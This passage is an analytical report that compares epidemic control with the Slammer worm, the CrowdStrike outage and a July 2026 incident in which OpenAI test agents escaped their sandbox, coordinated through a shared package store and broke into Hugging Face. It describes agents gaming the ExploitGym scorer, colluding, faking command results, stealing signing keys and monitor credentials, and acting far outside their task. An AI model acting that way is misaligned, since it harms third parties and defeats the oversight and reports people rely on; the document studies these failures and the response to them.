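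The regulator had a point, because a model cannot establish what would have happened. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the figure of 23,000, since it depends only on infections growing fast and a lockdown slowing them. Knock and colleagues also caution that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave. Some of the deaths avoided by July might then have happened in the autumn, unless the government had also acted earlier against the second wave. Even so, delaying infections had some value, because the UK approved its first vaccine that December.

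Acting early also does harm if the alarm proves false, as in the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. If a government locked down at every cluster of unexplained pneumonia, many of the lockdowns would be unnecessary, and people would soon stop complying.

### When containment gives way to slowing the spread

Isolation and tracing deal with one case at a time, so they work best while there are few cases. Thompson and colleagues list several ways an outbreak can become too large for them, such as more Ebola patients than secure rooms or more new cases than tracers can interview. Closures and limits on gatherings apply to everyone at once, so their effect depends much less on how many people are infected, but this also makes them far more expensive.

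Containment in the narrow sense ends when case-by-case measures can no longer keep R below 1. For SARS, that would have happened if cases had overwhelmed the hospitals. For COVID-19, isolating patients with symptoms probably could not have kept R below 1 however early it began, so testing or broader restrictions would also have been needed.

Even after that point, a government may still be able to shrink the outbreak. Knock and colleagues estimated that R in England fell to 0.68 in the middle of the first lockdown. At that rate, with a six-day generation time, infections fall tenfold in about five weeks. But if infections double every four days, they rise tenfold in less than two weeks. Each two-week delay therefore adds about five weeks of restrictions to get back to the same number of infections. The separate English study similarly estimated that acting a week earlier could have cut the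 time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

England eased its restrictions before the virus was gone, and R was above 1 in every region by mid-August. Whether an outbreak "can only be slowed" depends partly on how long people will put up with restrictions and partly on the goal. Thompson and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "under control": no transmission in an area, R below 1, and few enough severe cases for hospitals to cope. In 2022 and 2023 the UK aimed for R below 1 against mpox because local elimination did not seem possible in the time available. Even a country that stops transmission can see it return if travellers bring the disease back from places with fewer tests and tracers.

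According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable when ministers first considered it. The Inquiry thinks that earlier advisory restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some AI failures could spread in much the same way. For an AI system that can install itself on other computers, R would be the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down, and θ would be the share of those made before anyone could detect it. If each copy would make five more, 40 per cent of them before detection, then shutting down every copy as soon as it is detected would still leave R at 2. Defenders would then need earlier detection, because shutdown could not be any faster. A system that behaved normally until it had spread would have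 a θ close to 1. HIV also has a high θ, because most transmission happens before symptoms, and Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolation and tracing would have done little to control its early spread.

Counts of affected machines can also lag. If compromised accounts double every six hours and the security team works from a report compiled once a day, the true number can be 16 times the latest figure.

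A technique can spread between agents without any agent copying itself. If one agent finds a way around a restriction and writes it in a shared file, every agent that reads the file can use it. Shutting down the first agent does not remove the file, so responders have to find what the agent wrote as well as whom it contacted.

The comparison with epidemics is weakest where one company controls the software. Vaccinators have to reach people one by one, and the UK approved its first vaccine more than eight months after the first lockdown began. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, and fixing a million affected agents takes little more effort than fixing a thousand. The capacity limit K in the formula for the response window therefore hardly matters. It does matter if copies run on computers the company does not control, because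 each owner has to install the fix and some will be slow or refuse.

Computers connect less evenly than the people in simple epidemic models, who are all equally likely to meet. For example, one shared service may link thousands of agents. SARS also spread unevenly, with a few superspreading events causing a large proportion of all cases, and isolating those patients early would have changed the course of the epidemic. Disconnecting a shared service could be just as effective if responders find it early. However, a cleaned computer that still has the same flaw can be compromised again within minutes, whereas people who recover from an infection usually have some immunity.

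The biggest difference between an epidemic and an AI failure may be how fast the thing that spreads can adapt. Viruses adapt through random mutations, and the major coronavirus variants took many months to arise. Alpha spread more easily, and Omicron largely evaded antibodies from vaccines and earlier infections. An AI agent might notice that others like it were being shut down and change its behaviour during the same incident.

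This would undermine one of the most useful parts of Fraser and colleagues' method, which is to estimate R0 and θ from the first few hundred cases. If agents react to the response, those estimates describe how the agents behaved before it began. θ could rise even if no agent tried to hide, because responders remove the copies they can see and the less visible ones survive to make more. A rise can also mean that the response is working. As Thompson and colleagues explain, when people with symptoms isolate sooner, a larger share of the remaining infections comes from people without symptoms. To tell these two cases apart, responders need to know whether the total number of copies is falling, and they cannot learn that from the detected copies alone. Random checks of machines that have raised no alarm would help, much as a survey of blood donors finds unreported infections.

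## Faults that reach many machines: the Slammer worm and the CrowdStrike update

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without anyone's help, and the number of infected machines can double in seconds. On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before any network operator could respond. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but repairs took days.

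### Slammer's first ten minutes

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic that reached monitored blocks of internet addresses. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received one began to do the same.

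An earlier worm, Code Red, had to contact a machine and wait for a reply before it could attack, and the number of machines it had infected doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer fitted in a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so its speed depended mainly on how much data a machine's internet connection could carry. Early in the outbreak, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 packets a second.

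Roughly 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible internet addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one packet in 57,000 reached one. At 4,000 packets a second, each infected machine infected another about every 14 seconds. New victims started attacking at once, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. The measured time may be shorter because 75,000 is a minimum. The researchers could not count every infected machine, since a mistake in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever reaching their monitors.

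At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes 1,000 in about 85 seconds and 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because more and more packets went to machines that already had the worm and because the worm clogged the networks it spread through. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 packets a second, the total would have been 300 million a second, but the actual rate levelled off at about 55 million after three minutes.

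Slammer contained no code to steal or destroy data. As Moore, Paxson and colleagues explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), most of the damage came from infected machines flooding their own organisation's connection or crashing its network equipment. The worm disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and some of Bank of America's cash machines. Airlines also cancelled flights.

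Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the worm's packets. This was unusually easy because the packets all used port 1434, a numbered channel that carried little other important traffic. If Slammer had used the channel for web pages, the same block would have cut off websites. The block relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues add that if the worm had stopped sending packets after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

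Owners had far more time to prevent Slammer infections than to respond to them. A researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public, so owners had roughly six months to install it.

### How fast a quarantine has to be

People could not have stopped Slammer, so the remaining option was an automatic block, a kind of circuit breaker for networks. *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 paper by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, simulated how well one could work against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts a second to spread. It counted the worm as contained if, in 95 out of 100 runs, at most 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines were infected within 24 hours.

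They compared two methods. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and it worked only if the system blocked each machine within 20 minutes of infection. About one address in 12,000 led to a vulnerable machine, so at ten attempts a second an infected machine needed about 20 minutes to find another. A machine blocked sooner than that infects fewer than one other on average, which is the same as keeping R below 1 in an epidemic.

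Content filtering blocks any packet that matches the worm's code. It allowed up to two hours to respond, because one description of the worm stops every copy, whereas a blacklist needs a new entry for each infected machine. This advantage disappears if the worm keeps changing its code.

Defenders had much less time against faster worms. At 100 attempts a second, content filtering had to start within about 18 minutes, and at 1,000 it had to start within two minutes. In this model, a worm with a fifth as many targets spreads just as fast if it makes five times as many attempts. Slammer made 4,000 attempts a second against 75,000 machines, which is equivalent to about 830 a second against 360,000, so defenders would have had little more than two minutes to start filtering.

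Those figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. With the slower, Code Red-like worm and a two-hour response, filters at three-quarters of customer networks still let the worm infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through those providers. But a worm making 100 attempts a second infected at least 18 per cent even with filters at the 100 largest providers, however quickly they reacted. About 1 per cent of routes or fewer avoided the filters, but the worm reached enough vulnerable machines through them to keep spreading.

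The simulations assume perfect detection and leave out false alarms, which would cause automatic filters to block legitimate traffic across much of the internet. The results are therefore best read as the minimum a real system would have to achieve, and Moore and colleagues doubted that anyone could build one soon. Repair was slower still. After Code Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so after six weeks.

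### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. But an error in kernel code can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small configuration files that Falcon used to spot new attack techniques. These files were checked automatically but not released in stages, because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

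In February 2024 a new version of Falcon introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to check against them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first four rules sent to customers accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there. The automatic checker passed the rule because it was written as if 21 values would be supplied. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and Windows crashed.

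The faulty file went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike replaced it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Unlike a computer infected by a worm, a crashed computer did not spread the fault to others. Every machine fetched the file from the same source, so replacing it there stopped the spread at once.

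### Days of repair

If a computer crashed each time it started, it often could not stay online long enough to download the good file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart the machine first, preferably on a wired network, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi. If it crashed again, someone had to repair it by hand, which might require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the crash.

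CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, compared with the week before. These percentages make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include installations that never crashed. If a tenth of installations had crashed, 97 per cent online would mean that 30 per cent of the crashed ones were still down.

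In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) independently measured the outage's effect on US hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-connected systems to detect ransomware attacks, and just after the update they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. About 58 per cent of the hospital services whose recovery they timed came back within six hours, and about 8 per cent were out for more than 48 hours. The affected services included access to patient records, medical scans and fetal monitoring. The researchers could see only whether a system responded from outside, so they do not know how often staff worked around the problem or whether patients were harmed.

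CrowdStrike contained the failure in 78 minutes, but some customers were still repairing computers more than a week later. Containing it in 20 minutes would have reduced the number of machines that crashed, but each would have been just as hard to repair. To make repair easier, the machines needed a way to recover that did not depend on the part that had failed. For instance, a computer could keep the last working configuration file and return to it automatically after two failed starts.

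### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its configuration files in stages. An update goes first to a small test group, often called a canary. If monitoring finds no problem during a set waiting time, the update moves to a larger group. Otherwise, the company withdraws it. These waits loosen the coupling between the company and its customers' machines.

Suppose the company releases an update in four stages, reaching a total of 8,500 machines (0.1 per cent) after the first, 85,000 (1 per cent) after the second, 850,000 (10 per cent) after the third and all 8.5 million after the fourth. Suppose also that the company again takes 78 minutes to find a fault and withdraw the file.

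| Wait between stages | Stages started within 78 minutes | Machines exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 8,500,000 |
| 30 minutes | First three | 850,000 |
| 1 hour | First two | 85,000 |
| 2 hours | First only | 8,500 |

Two-hour waits between stages cut the number of crashed machines a thousandfold, even though the company responds no faster. Staging works only if the waits are longer than the company's response time, so a company that needs a day to notice a fault gains almost nothing from waits of an hour.

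The first group also has to be large and varied enough to reveal the fault. The July 2024 fault would probably have appeared on the first few machines. But if a fault crashes only one machine in 10,000, a group of 8,500 will have fewer than one crash on average, and the update may well go on to the next group. A fault can also stay hidden until a later change triggers it. CrowdStrike had already released the program code in stages, but none of them exposed the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs because no rule had yet used the last field. A company therefore has to stage each later change too, including changes to settings.

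Staging has a drawback when the update is urgent. With two-hour waits, most machines get the update six hours after the first group. That delay is harmless for a new feature, but protection against a worm like Slammer would arrive hours after the infection.

### When many users share one AI model

Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model through one provider, so a fault in the model can affect all of them at once. Engineers use the term "correlated failures" for failures that share a cause. The two blocked feedwater lines at Three Mile Island were probably an example.

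A related problem is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three reject only 1 in 1,000 good applicants. If they use one model that repeats its mistakes, each employer is as accurate as before, but 100 in 1,000 good applicants are rejected by all three.

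Copies of a language model don't always make identical mistakes, because their answers vary from run to run. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors match when agents answer forecasting questions. The correlation between agents using the same model averaged 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

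effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten agents were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the nine extra agents added little.

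*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such estimates depend heavily on the analyst's choices, and the apparent monoculture can almost disappear if those choices change. Two unrelated models will often agree because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Whether that counts as excessive agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from independent models. This matters for claims about why models agree, but less for someone choosing a backup, since a second model that fails on the same hard cases gives little protection whatever the reason. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a useful second opinion need not be less accurate.

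Central control makes some repairs much faster. Slammer could spread because thousands of owners had not installed a patch, but if someone finds a phrase that makes a hosted AI model ignore its safety rules, the provider can block the phrase on its own servers. Users of the model would also usually not have to repair their machines by hand, as was needed after the CrowdStrike update.

The same control lets a provider send a bad update to every customer at once, and many model faults are harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Among 1,000 checked answers, the provider would expect 11 wrong ones instead of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing customers would not reveal the fault, because they all get the same worse model. The provider has to compare the new version with the old one on the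 same large set of questions, and keep the first stage of the release running until it has enough answers.

If a model wrote insecure code for 10,000 companies during a 78-minute fault, each company would still have to find and replace that code itself after the provider withdrew the model. Companies that recorded which version of the model wrote each piece of code could search for the affected code, while the others might have to review all the code written that day. Withdrawing the model can also cause a correlated failure, because every service that relies on it stops at once. A hospital that uses the model to sort urgent messages would need an older version, another provider's model or enough staff to take over.

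## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came more than eight days after the break-in began and nearly six days after it ended. By comparison, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes.

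Most of the detail comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July. Its forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a log of events timed to the minute. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

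### The timeline

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieves a secret string, the flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared store called Artifactory, which linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart and had its own connection to the internet.

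| Date (times in UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first request for help in Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test run continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests |
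| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face access tokens | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Made a Hugging Face server reveal its own credentials | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many runs ended at once, including the main coordinators' | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
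| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Regained administrator rights at OpenAI | An alert sounded at 12:03, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies found that they were investigating the same incident |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the models involved |

These times give the following intervals.

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June | First leak from Hugging Face | About two weeks |
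| First leak from Hugging Face | Hugging Face credentials on the agents' message board | 26 minutes |
| First command on a Hugging Face server | Administrator access to several groups of servers | Under 13 hours |
| First leak | Last recorded action | 58 hours |
| First leak | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Last recorded action | OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 5 days 22 hours |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
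| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Shutdown of the last related model | 10 days |

### Warnings before the intrusion

The longest delay came before the intrusion. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, until Artifactory served as a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw one agent using the board and others reaching the internet.

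On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. Detection had succeeded, but the on-call staff made the wrong decision when they advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory. Staff opened an incident at 19:50 on 5 July and found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let the agents run commands. They had a clean Artifactory running five and a half hours later. OpenAI admits that at that point the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. Some of their colleagues had known about it for at least a week. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the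 memo about emergency cooling water had got lost in a similar way at Babcock & Wilcox.

Outside reporting gives some support to this part of OpenAI's account. On 24 July, before the technical report came out, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai of Reuters wrote that OpenAI had earlier found notes telling agents how to escape its restrictions. They could not establish whether the notes were linked to the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

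OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, after removing a shared password and blocking the flaw the agents had used. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the clean Artifactory came online, an agent reached an outside website. By that afternoon, agents were writing messages again, this time as folder names.

The rebuild had deleted the old messages but could not remove what the models had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents that found the new method came from a model it had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. It also found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels like these. METR's records suggest that a model without this history might have found the method too. The agent that founded the main board had been creating folders to test what Artifactory allowed, and it worked out only hours later that folder names could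 carry messages.

### How agents joined the board and the attack

The founding agent's task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag, so it posted a request for ideas. Within three hours 53 agents had posted on the board, and within six hours 76 had.

The number of agents using the board grew from one to 53 in three hours, which is almost six doublings, but the next three hours added only half a doubling. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it, and many of them arrived when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, according to METR's records. The board was open to any agent that looked in the right part of Artifactory, so its use could spread without the direct contact that an epidemic needs. OpenAI could therefore have slowed the growth considerably by launching no new tests, even if it had not known how to close the board.

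Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the traffic on the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model tested by OpenAI has solved. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything, and a calculated flag would have passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a second check, of their records, would reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had never switched on any such check. The agents divided into teams to find ways round the check they expected, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Some acted as recruiters, persuading agents that were running out of computing budget to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks.

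METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, while Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions. Either motive would explain the target, because the agents expected Hugging Face to hold records and datasets from similar tests.

Agents joined the attack far faster than they had joined the board. Early on 11 July, one agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return the contents of its own files. Another agent did the same and posted instructions. At that point about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90 per cent joined, although some perhaps only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but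 gave the value of the shared research and a wish to help their "peers" as reasons to join.

Most of the 533 agents had already spent hours looking for ways to cheat, so the 90 per cent figure shows how readily agents like these switched to a new target, and is little guide to how an ordinary agent would behave. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and if the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of them. The 90 per cent figure still matters for response time. An attacker who has to recruit people one by one gives defenders time to notice, but here hundreds of agents were already organised when the first working method appeared.

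### The weekend at Hugging Face

The attack began on a Saturday. Agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from reading files to running commands on a Hugging Face server, and they moved faster after that. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary of the forensic timeline, puts the first administrator access to a cluster (a group of servers managed together) at 22:43, six and a half hours after the first command. OpenAI puts that access closer to midnight. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours runs to the point at which agents also controlled the underlying machines in several clusters.

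According to Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents took 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds, which was too fast for anyone to review each one. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could count them because it recovered the agents' logs from an outside machine that they had taken over and used as a base.

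Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals eventually flagged the compromise. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

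Responders had about 18 hours between the first leak and the first administrator access. Hugging Face needed about 58 hours to end the attack, more than three times as long. If it could have noticed the attack only once the first command ran, it would have had six and a half hours to detect it, decide what to do and cut the agents off.

### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on Sunday 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and it saw no agents discussing when their budgets would run out. If so, the process may have had nothing to do with security, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

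The pace dropped afterwards. Hugging Face counted 3,892 actions on Sunday, about half of Saturday's number, and 1,130 on Monday. METR also points out that the attack had produced little of use for tricking the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue.

The attack continued for almost 37 hours without its coordinators. On Sunday afternoon agents collected database passwords, messaging tokens and dozens of keys for outside services. That night they joined Hugging Face's private network, and early on Monday they downloaded private source code. Hugging Face's staff then locked them out. One agent recorded that its credential no longer worked. Another took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded, and waited for it to recover.

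Hugging Face therefore ended the attack on its own systems, and the earlier loss of the coordinators made this easier. At Saturday's pace, the agents would have taken about 11,700 actions in those last 37 hours, but Hugging Face recorded about 5,000 on Sunday and Monday combined. Nobody can tell what the extra actions would have achieved, but Hugging Face seems to have been lucky.

The agents kept running after they were locked out of Hugging Face. They had already broken into Artifactory again at OpenAI that Monday morning, and they kept their access to it.

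For several days each company had part of the explanation. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's conference talk (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation.

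### The keys left in Artifactory

Artifactory recognises an administrator by a token, a short piece of data digitally signed with a secret key. It accepts any token with a valid signature. A stolen token works until it expires or the owner cancels it, but someone who steals the signing key can keep making new tokens until the owner replaces the key, even if the old tokens are cancelled.

Agents stole Artifactory's signing key on the morning of 13 July and used it to make themselves administrators. They left the key, the material needed to decrypt it and the code for forging tokens in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read without a password. Six days later, agents running a different OpenAI model found these files, decrypted the key, forged a new token and regained administrator rights.

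The agents did not have to repeat the original break-in or keep any program from it running, so the usual signs of a continuing intrusion, such as an unfamiliar background program, might have been absent.

A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when it detected unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts. At 14:43 the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, which could have helped an attacker to silence it. At 15:59 they took full control of the machine that Artifactory ran on, and they later created a new administrator account. They solved an ExploitGym challenge at 17:34, three minutes before staff began to stop the runs.

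Within hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the whole cluster, because it is hard to be sure that an attacker who controlled a system has left no files behind.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with stolen passwords. The agents had scrambled much of what they sent, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets involved. Cancelling only those would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face turned to AI to decode the traffic, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack code. It then ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours a job it would have expected to take days.

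OpenAI also had to shut down the models themselves. By 23 July its staff had reported that every workload in the responsible model family was shut down. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. It then found one more saved version, which had little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running copy on its own computers, so it would probably struggle to find them all on anyone else's.

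### Testing OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

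| Date | What happened | Likely result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff let the run continue | A pause within an hour, if the alert counted as severe |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted tests | Little change, because the rule does not decide when to restart |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not detect the attack | No change unless the new monitors raised an alert |
| 19 July | Staff began stopping runs after 5 hours 34 minutes | A pause by 13:03 |

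On 19 July the rule would have saved four and a half hours. The agents had probably regained control of Artifactory by the time of the alert, but a pause at 13:03 would have come 100 minutes before they read the 956 secrets and almost three hours before they took over the underlying machine.

The rule's most valuable feature is that staff would need proof that an alert was false before letting a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. But staff could still disagree about what counts as false. The June alert was accurate, and staff knew that it came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, so a responder could call the behaviour expected and let the run continue. The rule would work better if it also required a pause whenever an agent really had acted outside its task.

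A fast pause achieves little if the company restarts too soon. OpenAI in effect paused the tests on 5 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The company has promised to clarify who has the authority to approve restoration, but it has set no time or test for this comparable to the 30 minutes.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. The timeline makes this plausible. By 04:38 on 10 July, a day before the first leak, agents had used the internet, started the message board and gained full control of a sandbox's host machine, but they had not yet found the 14 Hugging Face tokens. Even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have left about 18 hours to spare.

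METR found that about 7 per cent of the records it studied contained faked results, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The agents were unusually open about this in their reasoning, which they did not seem to expect anyone to check. METR saw the faked results in its copies of the records, whereas OpenAI maintains that no tampering reached the logs its monitors use. If both are right, they must be describing different logs.

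The claim is still about a past event that OpenAI's engineers already understood when they assessed the new monitor. A fair test would use attacks they had not seen and count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one of every 1,000 runs, a batch of 20,000 runs would produce 20 false alarms, each with a 30-minute deadline. Staff would soon be tempted to dismiss them quickly, as Knight's staff ignored their automatic emails.

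Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI staff had seen the message board in May and June and had found an administrator-level break-in on 5 July. Better monitoring shortens detection time, but judging by this record, the company also needed to be more ready to stop its own tests.

### What the investigators could check

METR's report supports the account of the agents' behaviour much more than the account of OpenAI's response. Its agreed scope ended on 13 July, so it did not cover the recovery of the keys or the response on 19 July. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes. The evidence for the eight-day delay therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own log, although Satter and colleagues had reported from unnamed sources that the company noticed late. OpenAI also asked outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its main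 findings, but it paid them for the work.

The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI's staff extracted the data, and the company could remove confidential details from the published report. The investigators started with about 285 records chosen by OpenAI. They asked for more and eventually had about 1,300, which they believe covered more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

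The material was far too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. METR also acknowledges that it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

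These limits don't change the broad outline, because Hugging Face's logs, OpenAI's log and the agents' messages agree closely on when the main events happened. The reasons behind decisions made by people at OpenAI are the least certain part, and no independent investigator has yet examined them.

### An outlier or a warning

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, and expects criminals to copy the method. But it also calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that accompany its commercial products reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

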